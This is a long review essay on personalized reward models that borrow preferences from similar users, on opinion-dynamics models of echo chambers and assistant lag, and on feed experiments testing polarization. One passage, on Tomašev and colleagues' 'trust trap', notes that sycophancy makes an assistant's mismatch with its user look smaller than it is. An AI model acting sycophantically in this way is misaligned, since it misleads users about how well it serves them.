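A new user has no embedding, and CoPL gives her one without any further training. It finds the users who are two steps away along positive edges, which means people who picked an answer that she also picked. Her embedding is a weighted average of theirs:

newcomer's embedding = Σ weight_u × embedding_u

weight_u is proportional to (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/κ)

Here p₁ is the graph's estimate of the chance that neighbor u would have made the newcomer's first choice, p₂ is the same estimate for her second choice, and so on. The parameter κ sets how selective the average is, as T does in FedCRF.

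Suppose the newcomer has made two choices and has three such neighbors. The graph gives the first neighbor probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of making the same choices, the second 0.8 and 0.7, and the third 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.72, 0.56 and 0.27. If κ were 1, the weights would be 46%, 36% and 17%. At the value CoPL uses, 0.07, the first neighbor gets 97% and the third practically nothing, so the newcomer's profile is almost entirely copied from the first neighbor.

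Because the weights are positive and add up to one, the estimate for the woman in the care-home example always falls within the range of her neighbors' values. If their values on some dimension run from 0.2 to 0.9, hers cannot be 1.4, even if that is the right value for her. Averaging can also lose unusual combinations of preferences. Suppose she likes blunt prose but believes that children should look after their parents at home. If one neighbor is blunt and puts her own life first, and another is gentle and puts duty first, averaging them makes her only partly blunt and partly dutiful, whatever the weights.

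For answers in the survey, the newcomer's predicted score is the same weighted average of her neighbors' scores. If every neighbor would score answer A above answer B, the system predicts that she prefers A, whatever the weights. Predictions for new answers are less tightly bound to her neighbors' preferences, because her embedding passes through the gate first, but the gate can select only adapters trained on earlier users' choices.

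An alternative is to fit the newcomer's embedding directly to her own choices, which could place her anywhere. CoPL tested this with 16 choices per newcomer. Accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 61.6% for the weighted average and 59.9% for a plain average of the neighbors, so keeping newcomers within the range of existing users helped. This constraint works like shrinkage, since 16 choices are too few to locate anyone reliably. But every newcomer in the test belonged to one of four groups, each with 2,500 existing members who followed the same rule as she did. None lay outside the range of existing users, so the test could not measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy for someone who does.

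### Ten thousand simulated users

CoPL's main tests used 10,000 simulated users, built from a dataset of answers rated for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. In the two-group version, half the users always pick the more helpful answer and half the more honest one, with eight choices per user. The four-group version uses all four attributes, with 16 choices per user. The table shows how often the smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, correctly predicted existing users' choices between new answers, according to *CoPL*.

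| Model | Two groups, all pairs | Pairs where the groups agree | Pairs where they disagree | Four groups, all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One uniform model | 61.8% | 74.5% | 49.9% | 56.2% |
| VPL | 61.1% | 72.7% | 50.3% | 56.0% |
| PAL | 60.0% | 70.8% | 49.8% | 57.0% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 71.2% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| One model per group, true groups known | 64.5% | 71.9% | 57.7% | 61.5% |

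When two groups of equal size want opposite answers, no single ranking can predict their choices better than chance, no matter how much data is available. VPL and PAL also did no better than chance on these pairs, which suggests that they had learned only what the groups had in common. CoPL scored seven points higher than the uniform model where the groups disagreed and about three points lower where they agreed, so it was two points ahead overall. With four groups, it led by more than six points.

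That lead came almost entirely from the graph. Replacing the graph's embeddings with ones that the reward model had to learn for each user lowered accuracy with four groups from 62.6% to 56.8%, close to the uniform model's. Removing the selectable adapters lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

On answers already in the survey, the graph was much more accurate than the reward model, predicting users' unrecorded choices with 85% accuracy for two groups and 90% for four. The system therefore identified similar users fairly well and lost most of its accuracy in judging unfamiliar text. CoPL's designers suspect that their language models were too small to detect subtle differences between answers. They may be right, although moving from 2 to 7 billion parameters raised CoPL's accuracy by less than half a point.

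CoPL's success in these tests cannot show that a shared taste in prose predicts shared values. Each simulated user always follows one rule, so the assumption that people who choose alike want the same things is true by construction. The rules also concern qualities of an answer, such as its helpfulness or honesty, rather than moral or political views.

### Real users

Researchers have tested several of these methods on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from 21 language models in live conversations, many of them about values and controversial topics. Using fewer than four examples per person on average, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices for people in the training data, compared with 70.8% for PAL and 62.5% for one shared model. For people outside the training data, PAL fell to 59.0%, below the shared model's 61.0%.

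A later test did not reproduce LoRe's advantage. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same methods on nearly the same set of PRISM users. LoRe reached 63.0%, PAL 61.5% and VPL 64.3%, while the shared model reached 64.4%. Both teams averaged their results over 20 random splits of the users, and results varied by only about a point, so chance cannot explain the eight-point difference between LoRe's scores in the two papers.

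The strength of the shared model may explain part of the disagreement. Both teams tested on the Reddit summaries with 100 examples per training user. Bose and colleagues' shared model reached 60.0%, and LoRe beat it by 5.6 points. Cai and colleagues' shared model reached 67.8%, and LoRe beat it by half a point. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the large gain on PRISM is weak evidence that personalization helps real people this much.

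Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, also found a shared model hard to beat. They built a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench from 723 PRISM users and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept requests that seemed to leave room for personal taste and pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, VPL predicted 58.2% of choices on PRISM and PAL predicted 54.2%, while one shared reward model predicted 64.3%. The shared model had an advantage because it trained on the full datasets before filtering, but a company would also have plenty of general data and only a little from each person.

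Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, does not use data from similar users. A language model generates possible explanations for why a person picked one answer over another, and the system keeps those that help predict her other choices. It then condenses them into a written persona and adds a few of her past choices as examples. Giving the persona and examples to a 70-billion-parameter judge model raised its accuracy from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM and from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena. Adding them to the shared reward model made no clear difference.

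On the same benchmark, a person's past choices were generally more informative than demographic stereotypes. Giving the judge a PRISM user's demographic details, but none of her choices, improved accuracy by about three points for the smallest of three judges and one point for the middle one, and did not help the largest.

The personas also give a rough idea of what a system can learn from everyday choices. When Ryan and colleagues sorted the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the largest themes were analytical depth, with 93 personas, and structured information, with 82, while social and environmental concerns had eight. If that pattern is typical, the groups a system forms from ordinary feedback will mostly reflect how people like their answers presented, and only occasionally what they value. PRISM emphasizes contested topics, so it is a better dataset for finding groups of people who share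 values, but the gains from personalization on it are small or disputed.

These accuracy figures do not measure the answers people would receive from a language model tuned to the scores, so they do not show whether different groups would get substantively different advice. Bose and colleagues note that researchers usually cannot go back to the people in an old dataset and ask what they think of a newly written answer.

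### Two methods from 2026

Cai and colleagues' own method, meta reward modeling, did slightly better than the shared model on real users. It reached 65.3% on PRISM, 0.9 points ahead, and 69.6% on the Reddit summaries, 1.8 points ahead. Like LoRe, it gives each user a mixture of common reward functions, here only two. Unlike LoRe, it trains the starting weights so that one small adjustment is enough to suit a new person. During training, the system adjusts the weights to a tenth of a user's choices, tests the result on the rest, and changes the starting weights and the common functions so that the next adjustment will work better.

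The method uses everyone's data to set a starting point for a new user, then adjusts it using only her own choices. It does not compare users with one another, so it shrinks its estimate of her preferences toward the whole population rather than toward a group of similar users.

The model's training also gives extra weight to the users it serves worst, which is one of several ways to protect minority preferences. But one version of the model was right only 38% of the time for the 10% of new PRISM users for whom it was least accurate. This is partly due to chance, because each person supplied few test conversations, but many people evidently gained little from the improvement in average accuracy.

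Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, rely on similar users much more directly. Their reward model writes out a description of what the user seems to want in the current situation, turns it into a list of weighted criteria, and scores each answer against them. The system converts these descriptions into embeddings and sorts them into clusters, which it calls user prototypes. When a user asks something, it scores each candidate answer several times from her own history. It then finds the most similar users with the same prototype and scores the answer again from each of their histories:

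final score = average score from her own history + average score from similar users' histories

The two averages count equally no matter how much the system knows about her, whereas the shrinkage formula gives other people's data less weight as her own accumulate. Suppose her own history gives answer A 6 points and answer B 7, while her neighbors' histories give A 8 points and B 4. A wins by 14 to 11, even though her own history favors B.

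Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on standard benchmarks for personalized reward models, and about 3% more from the extra scoring. The second gain comes from both the repeated scoring of a user's own history and the scores from similar users, so it cannot all be due to similar users.

### What companies disclose about their assistants

The personalization that companies have publicly described for deployed assistants relies mainly on memory: the assistant stores information from a user's earlier conversations and uses it in later answers. Ryan and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's memory by having a language model write one to five notes about a user after each interaction, then showing all the notes to a judge. This raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 58.1%, but made almost no difference for the largest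 judge on either dataset. Because the notes come from one person's conversations, this kind of memory does not pool data across users, and audits of it cannot measure the effects of pooling.

Companies may also train a model on feedback from many users at once, but that alone only shapes the baseline that all users share. It is not publicly known whether any widely used assistant also pools data from similar users. Companies have studied the idea. LoRe came partly from Meta, and P-GenRM came from Alibaba. But publishing a method doesn't prove that a company uses it in a product, and outsiders could hardly tell from an assistant's answers whether it does.

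An established service may also have less need to borrow preferences from similar users. Ryan and colleagues note that academic tests usually have fewer than 25 choices per person, while a company could collect hundreds of conversations. With that much data on the relevant subject, other people's preferences add little accuracy. Pooling would still help with new users and with new subjects, such as when someone who has had 300 conversations about recipes and spreadsheets first asks about her father.

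## How could borrowing from similar users shut out correction?

A group can lose touch with outside views, even without censorship, if each person gives weight only to people who already think roughly as she does. Researchers study this with models of opinion dynamics, which are simple rules for how people revise their views after hearing other people's. Several newer models add a recommender system or an assistant, but none of them describes an assistant that pools data from similar users. Whether their results carry over to such an assistant depends on which assumptions produce them.

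### Averaging with people nearby

Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002) analyzes one of the best-known rules for how people update their opinions. Each person's opinion is a number. In every round, she replaces it with the average of all opinions within a distance ε of her own, including her own, and ignores everyone further away.

Suppose six people hold views on what children owe their aging parents, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

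| Round | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.325, 0.675, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 2 | no change | 0.24, 0.24, 0.35, 0.65, 0.76, 0.76 |
| 3 | no change | 0.37, 0.37, 0.5, 0.5, 0.63, 0.63 |
| 4 | no change | all at 0.5 |

With ε at 0.25, two camps form in one round and then stop moving. With ε at 0.45, only the people at 0.3 and 0.7 are close enough to influence each other across the middle at first, but they bring the others into agreement. The switch from two camps to agreement happens when ε reaches 0.4, the distance between those two people. Without those two, the other four would stay divided even with ε at 0.45.

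The split depends on the cut-off. If each person kept a fixed weight on every other person, however small, the group would always approach agreement. For example, if everyone in the two camps gave 1% weight to the other camp's average, the gap between the camps would shrink by 2% a round and halve in about 34 rounds. The weight can also fade, as long as it fades slowly. In an example from Hegselmann and Krause, one person listens to another who never changes his mind. She ends up agreeing with him completely if her weight on his view in round t is 1/t, but moves only halfway towards it if the weight is 1/t².

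Pooling methods apply a similar cut-off for the user. At CoPL's usual setting, a newcomer's closest match can supply nearly all of her profile, and people who choose differently supply almost nothing. But CoPL averages its estimates of what people want, while Hegselmann and Krause's rule averages the opinions themselves. If the woman in the care-home example dislikes her neighbors' favorite advice when she gets it, her next rating will show that she differs from them, so the camps form only if the advice changes her mind.

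### Discounting evidence from the other side

Hegselmann and Krause's rule does not account for facts. In a later version, some or all of the people are also drawn toward a true answer, and if everyone is drawn even slightly, they all eventually reach it. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) investigated in *Scientific Polarization* how a false belief could survive among people who care about the truth and share their evidence honestly.

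The agents choose between two actions. They all know that action A succeeds half the time, but none of them knows whether action B is slightly better or slightly worse. Each agent takes the action that looks better to her and shares the results, and all of them update their beliefs. But they treat one another's results as uncertain, and the further apart two agents' beliefs are, the less each trusts the other's evidence.

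Suppose treatment B succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time, and a doctor who uses treatment A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is better. A colleague reports 60 successes in 100 patients with B. If the doctor took this at face value, her estimate would rise to 96%. If she discounts it entirely because the colleague believes in B and she doesn't, her estimate stays at 30%. She also keeps using A, so she will never collect evidence about B herself. O'Connor and Weatherall found that groups whose members discount evidence in this way can split permanently, and that their beliefs are then typically less accurate.

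They compare this to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe the infection can outlast a short course of antibiotics, so they prescribe long ones. Most disagree and point to trials in which long courses brought no benefit. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but the majority regards the minority as quacks, and the minority suspects its critics of serving industry.

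Nguyen defines echo chambers by distrust, which pooling does not create. But pooling could have the same effect as distrust if it keeps people from seeing evidence that would change their minds. For example, a family that chose a care home has no experience of looking after a frail parent at home. If the families who tried it are in another cluster, the assistant may rarely pass on what they learned.

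The model shows that distrust can divide truth-seekers, but not how often it does. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) reports a related finding, that a wish to conform could keep scientists divided, and describes it as a "how-possibly" result. It also notes that distrust and conformity would need almost completely different remedies.

### Recommenders trained on behavior they shaped

A recommender can make people act more alike even if their tastes never change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user in turn picks the item with the highest value of

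(position in the list)^−0.8 × how much she expects to like it

By this formula, the tenth item must look more than six times as attractive as the first to be chosen over it. The system records her choice as evidence of what she likes and trains on it, although the choice partly reflects what the system put at the top.

The simulations compared systems trained once with systems retrained after every round. Users' behavior grew more alike across the whole population, and each user also behaved more like her nearest neighbors. More retraining strengthened the effect. The baseline was an ideal recommender, which gives each user the items that suit her best. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a tool for simulating such systems, summarizes the result as more uniform behavior than this baseline would have produced. The users whose behavior converged most also tended to get less value from their choices.

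Two of the simulated systems, matrix factorization and filtering by social contacts, pool data across users, so these results are the most direct theoretical support for the fear about pooling. But they concern what people choose, not what they value. A user freed from the recommender would go back to her old choices.

*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) models users whose tastes do change. Users tend to approve of items that match their interests, and each reaction moves those interests toward an approved item or away from a rejected one. In simulations based on 7,375 users of a product-review site, recommendations became less varied and socially connected users generally became more similar. Tang and colleagues call these outcomes inevitable, but their proof that users converge covers only pairs who already share a strong enough leaning toward one category. The proof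 also assumes that the recommender doesn't take users' social contacts into account, so it doesn't depend on pooling. It includes no source of new interests outside the recommender.

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) adds a social network to the bounded-confidence rule. Its 500 simulated users update their opinions by averaging the posts close to their own view. They may also unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post instead. When the system recommended posts by similarity of opinion, the network tended to separate into like-minded groups before opinions moved apart. Polarization came later than under a system that recommended friends of friends, but was eventually stronger. If assistants worked in the same way, a survey of users' opinions could show little polarization while the groups were already losing contact. But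 the result depends on people changing whom they follow, and an assistant's user has no list of accounts to unfollow.

### An assistant that holds its user back

The most detailed model of personalized assistants comes from Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a user's values as a list of numbers, V. The assistant keeps its own estimate of them, M, and a further list, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in her current circumstances. At each step, both V and M change:

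new M = M + λ × (V − M)

new V = V + α × (M − V) + w_learn × (E − V) + w_soc × (neighbors' average − V) + random exploration

The assistant updates its estimate of the user's values at the rate λ. The user learns from her circumstances at the rate w_learn and is drawn toward her social contacts at the rate w_soc. The α term represents the assistant's influence, which pulls her toward its estimate. Because that estimate is a running average of her past values, the assistant pulls her back toward values she used to hold.

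If circumstances change at a steady speed of v per step, the user and assistant also move at that speed once the system settles, but they lag behind the circumstances. If everyone faces the same change, social influence does not alter the average user's path. The defaults are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w_learn = 0.05.

1. The assistant moves by λ times its distance from the user. To keep up with v, it must trail her by v/λ, or 10v.
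2. Its influence therefore holds her back by α × 10v, or v, at every step.
3. To advance by v anyway, she needs a pull of 2v from her circumstances. That pull is 0.05 times her distance from E, so she must be 40v behind.

In general, her lag is

(α + λ) / (λ × w_learn) × v

Without the assistant's influence (α = 0), the lag is 20v, so the assistant doubles it at the default values. Tomašev and colleagues prove that more influence always worsens the result in this setting. But slow updating matters just as much. If the assistant updated its record completely at every step (λ = 1), the lag would be only 22v.

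The user has no easy way to notice the problem. In the model, she relies on the assistant with a probability that depends only on how well it matches her:

chance of use = e^(−γ × (distance between V and M)²)

With the default γ of 5 and a drift of 0.002 per step, the assistant lags behind her by 0.02, and she uses it 99.8% of the time. She would rely on it just as much if both of them were far out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap. Sycophancy worsens the trap by making the mismatch look smaller than it is.

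They also simulate a sudden change in circumstances and follow the users for 120 steps. A population under strong influence, with α at 0.5, stays badly adapted throughout and keeps relying on its assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as being trapped, but the equations suggest that the assistants delay recovery without preventing it. At the default learning rates, and with no further change, about 37% of the gap would remain after 120 steps, compared with 6% when α is 0.1 and almost nothing without an assistant. One of the paper's theorems implies that the rest would disappear too, as long as users learn from their circumstances at all, because the system always returns to equilibrium.

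That changes if the assistant also controls what she sees of the world. In one extension, a share φ of what she takes to be her circumstances is actually the assistant's record of her own values. The lag grows from 40v to 90v when φ is 0.5 and to 490v when φ is 0.9, and it grows without limit as φ approaches 1. This extension comes closest to the worry about correction, because people increasingly use assistants to find information as well as to discuss it.

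Other extensions describe how one person's delay can affect other people:

- If a few very well-connected people are stuck with outdated assistants, they hold back the whole network far more than their numbers would suggest.
- If institutions follow public opinion, slow users slow down the institutions as well. When institutions respond as quickly as people learn, circumstances change at half the speed they otherwise would, and the default assistant reduces this to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

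As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's influence whenever the user falls behind. The assistant's record must also update faster at such times, or it will pull her back once the influence returns. But a real assistant would have to know how far she is from E, and they concede that developers would need an indirect measure of that distance.

For questions of value, E is the hardest part of the model to accept because it equates the right values for a person with whatever succeeds in current circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that circumstances can change for the worse, as when a society abandons protections for human rights, and that an assistant might then protect people by anchoring them to their earlier values. The model's default numbers are also illustrative, so the doubling shows how the mechanism works but does not predict how large the effect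 would be.

### Collapse into a single average

The same equations can also produce the opposite danger, where different groups lose their differences. Suppose two groups live in circumstances that suit values of +1 and −1. By default, members influence one another as strongly as they learn from their own circumstances, and the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. With stronger social influence, they meet at zero, which suits neither group. Tomašev and colleagues call this normative mode collapse.

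Personal assistants do not cause this collapse. When circumstances are stable, each assistant's record eventually catches up with its user, so the assistant stops pulling on the user. The outcome depends on whom people listen to. In simulations with random social ties, the groups blurred together. When people regularly reconnected to the ten others whose values were closest to their own, distinct groups emerged.

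Values set by the developer have a more lasting effect. In a further extension, the assistant's record is drawn toward a fixed set of values as well as toward its user. If those values lie at zero and attract the record as strongly as the user does, the two groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never meet. Adding the default social influence brings them to +0.25 and −0.25. So a developer who gave up personalization to avoid dividing people into groups could instead push them all toward the same values.

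Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, compared shared and personalized models directly, though for writing style instead of values. Each author has a preferred style that never changes, and adopts the model's style to a degree c. A personalized model learns from a mixture of the author's own text, with weight ρ, and everyone's text, with weight 1 − ρ. In the long run, the share of the original difference between two authors that survives is

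(1 − c) / (1 − ρ × c)

If c is 0.5, half the difference remains at ρ = 0, three-quarters at ρ = 2/3, and all of it at ρ = 1. In simulations with 100 authors, a standard measure of diversity rose from 0.057 to 0.171 as ρ increased from 0 to 1.

This is good news about personalization, but a diverse population is not necessarily open to correction, since it could stay diverse while nobody in it learned from anyone else. A fully personalized model preserves differences by returning each author's own style to her, and no author in this setup ever needs a new style. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people's circumstances change, so the same behavior holds them back.

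*The Lock-in Hypothesis* shows that false beliefs can become fixed even without clusters. In its formal model, many users and one assistant try to estimate an unknown quantity. Users make their own observations and report their beliefs to the assistant, which combines the reports and tells everyone the result. Each user treats this result as independent evidence, although it already includes her own view. Suppose a user says that home care is usually better. The assistant counts her opinion and reports that people lean toward home care, which she takes as confirmation. Her next report is more confident, and the assistant includes it in its next answer.

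If there are n users, the assistant gives weight a to each user's belief, and each user gives weight b to the assistant's, the group becomes locked into a false belief whenever

n × a × b > 1

With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, where 1 would mean trusting the other party as much as oneself. Below the threshold, everyone converges on the truth. If each cluster had its own assistant, the threshold would depend on the number of users in the cluster. A cluster of 25 would need weights above 0.2, so dividing users into small groups makes lock-in harder at any given level of trust. But it might also raise trust, because people more easily believe an assistant that seems to understand them.

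The paper also reports simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized their own views. On all four topics tested, the copies converged on a position near one end of the scale. The copies received no new outside evidence, and language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

The paper's evidence from real conversations is mixed. It measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in messages from 167,062 ChatGPT users over a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates studied. In an analysis of individual heavy users, all six measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. All users shared these models,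 so the results are not evidence about clusters of similar users.

### What each result depends on

| Model | What it assumes | What carries the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hegselmann and Krause | People average with everyone within ε | They give no weight at all to anyone further away |
| O'Connor and Weatherall | People share honest results and use the option that looks best | They discount results from people who disagree |
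| Chaney and colleagues | Tastes are fixed, and users favor items near the top | The system treats choices it influenced as pure evidence of taste |
| Tang and colleagues | Users approve of what matches their interests | Interests follow the recommendations |
| Zhao and colleagues | People ignore distant opinions and can change whom they follow | The system selects posts by similarity of opinion |
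| Tomašev and colleagues | Each user has her own assistant, and circumstances keep changing | The assistant pulls her toward an outdated record |
| Thejaswi and colleagues | Authors partly adopt a model's style | Each author's preferred style never changes |
| *The Lock-in Hypothesis* | Users and one assistant exchange beliefs | Both sides count the same evidence repeatedly |

Chaney and colleagues simulated some recommenders that learn from similar users, but the users' preferences in their simulations cannot change. The assistant in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* learns from all its users together, and the personalized models of Thejaswi and colleagues learn from one author and from the whole population. Neither gives extra weight to similar users. Tomašev and colleagues let values change, but each assistant learns from a single user. Their main result concerns how a person becomes anchored to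 her own past, which could happen through ordinary memory without data from anyone else.

### Adding pooling to the equations

In one of Tomašev and colleagues' extensions, two users never meet, but their assistants learn from each other. If the assistants learn from each other much faster than from their users, their records converge, and each assistant stays permanently misaligned with its own user. This would be a simple form of pooling if only the assistants of similar users learned from one another.

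To see the effect of borrowing, we can change the equations slightly so that the assistant's record tracks a mixture of the user's own values and her cluster's average, with weight p on the average. We leave out social influence.

Pooling does not make a cluster slower to respond to a change that all its members experience. Individual differences cancel out, so the average member trails changing circumstances by 40v, the same as with a private assistant.

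It does affect a member who learns something that the others have not. Suppose the woman's father moves into a care home and is miserable there, and this experience alone would move her one point away from her cluster's view. With a private assistant she would get there eventually, because its record would catch up with her. With a pooled assistant, she stops at

w_learn / (w_learn + α × p)

A pooled assistant permanently reduces how far she changes her mind, whereas a private one delays the change. If p is 0.69, the group's weight in the earlier shrinkage example, she moves only 0.42 points. If the record is simply the cluster's average, she moves 0.33 points.

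On the other hand, pooling passes some of what she has learned on to others. If 10% of the cluster had the same experience, private assistants would leave them at 1 and the other 90% at 0. With pooling, the 10% would settle at about 0.48 and the others would move slightly, to about 0.06. The cluster's average is 0.1 either way.

All this assumes she stays in the same cluster. A system that regroups its users as their ratings change might move her, and the others who had her experience, into a cluster that already shares their new view. Their assistants would then stop holding them back. But their old cluster would lose the only members whose ratings reflected life in the care home, and the remaining 90% would drift back to 0.

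## Have recommender systems polarized their users?

Models of opinion dynamics show what could happen if people's opinions drift toward the content a system recommends. Most tests of whether this drift occurs have used social media feeds and video recommendations, where researchers can change what thousands of users see and then ask them about their opinions.

Studies of "polarization" often merge three outcomes. A feed could show the woman in the care-home example fewer posts by people who looked after a parent at home, which is narrower exposure. It could turn her view that a care home is often the better choice into a view that it always is, which is a stronger attitude. Or it could leave her opinion unchanged but make her think worse of people who disagree, which is hostility. Researchers call hostility between political parties affective polarization. They usually measure it with a feeling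 thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and researchers at Meta ran joint experiments on the company's platforms, Facebook and Instagram. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one that reduced how much users saw from their own political side. A Facebook classifier scored every adult US user from left to right, and a page's score was the average for the people who followed it or shared its posts. So a page counted as like-minded if its audience leaned the same way as the user. This resembles how a recommender learns from similar users, except that only political similarity counted.

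Exposure on Facebook was lopsided but rarely extreme. The median user got 50.4% of the content they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing political views. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Politics and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

The experiment included 23,377 users and ran from September 24 to December 23. Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources further down the treated users' feeds, which cut the share of such posts they saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

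However, the treatment was a weak test of correction. Treated users saw about 71 posts a day from sources on the other side, compared with about 55 in the control group. If 7% of the additional posts were political, treated users saw roughly one more political post a day. Posts from sources on neither side replaced most of the like-minded posts that the treatment removed. Treated users also reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

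*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their positions on issues and their hostility to the other party did not change significantly. In a news release from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Guess concluded that algorithms strongly shape what people encounter on a platform, but that there is "limited evidence" that they affect people's attitudes off it.

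### Slanted video recommendations

The Facebook experiments made feeds less one-sided. Nyhan and colleagues chose not to test more one-sided feeds for ethical reasons, and they warn that adding like-minded content might do harm even if reducing it has no benefit. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did run such a test in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a website they built to look like YouTube. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments about gun control or the minimum wage.

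In the first three experiments, each participant watched an opening video and then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. A balanced system offered two videos from each side. A slanted system offered three that agreed with the video the participant had just watched and one that didn't. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals who got balanced recommendations, and conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 points less often. But their opinions hardly changed, with two exceptions, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. Conservatives there ended up 0.03 points further to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 points further.

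In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a series of increasingly extreme videos, while others watched a series that stayed at the same level of extremity. The escalation made no difference. Moderates who watched conservative videos ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who watched liberal ones, so the videos could persuade people a little.

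Liu and colleagues did not personalize recommendations based on viewing history, so their results concern the effect of one-sided material, regardless of why it is recommended.

### Hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) varied how hostile the posts in people's feeds were, whereas both earlier sets of experiments varied which side people heard from. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

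After three days without changes, the extension spent a week either moving these posts down or adding more of them from the participant's own side. People who saw fewer became 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, while people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings about the other party take about three years to change that much. Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterward.

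Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers helps explain why the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues worked when the Facebook experiment did not. Nyhan and colleagues showed people more of the views missing from their feeds, which remedies a bubble, while Piccardi and colleagues reduced the material that leads people to despise those who hold such views. Of the earlier field experiments that only showed people more from the other party, one reduced polarization and another increased it.

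The newest and longest experiment supports the finding about hostility but suggests the effect is small. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested feed rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants got either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, which favored material such as constructive posts, credible news, or posts that defied stereotypes of each party.

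Across the five alternative rankings, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by an average of about 1.5 degrees. Only two of the rankings individually had a statistically significant effect. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other inserted news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum. The effect of the added news is puzzling, because people who got it did not score significantly better on questions about the news. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

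### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm that X used in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

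Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on users' politics, as on Facebook and Instagram. But users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of opinions about policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching in either direction did not change party loyalty or affective polarization.

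The difference seems to come from whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organizations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the study, a chronological feed for these users would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led her to, so her feed stays much the same, and perhaps her opinions do too.

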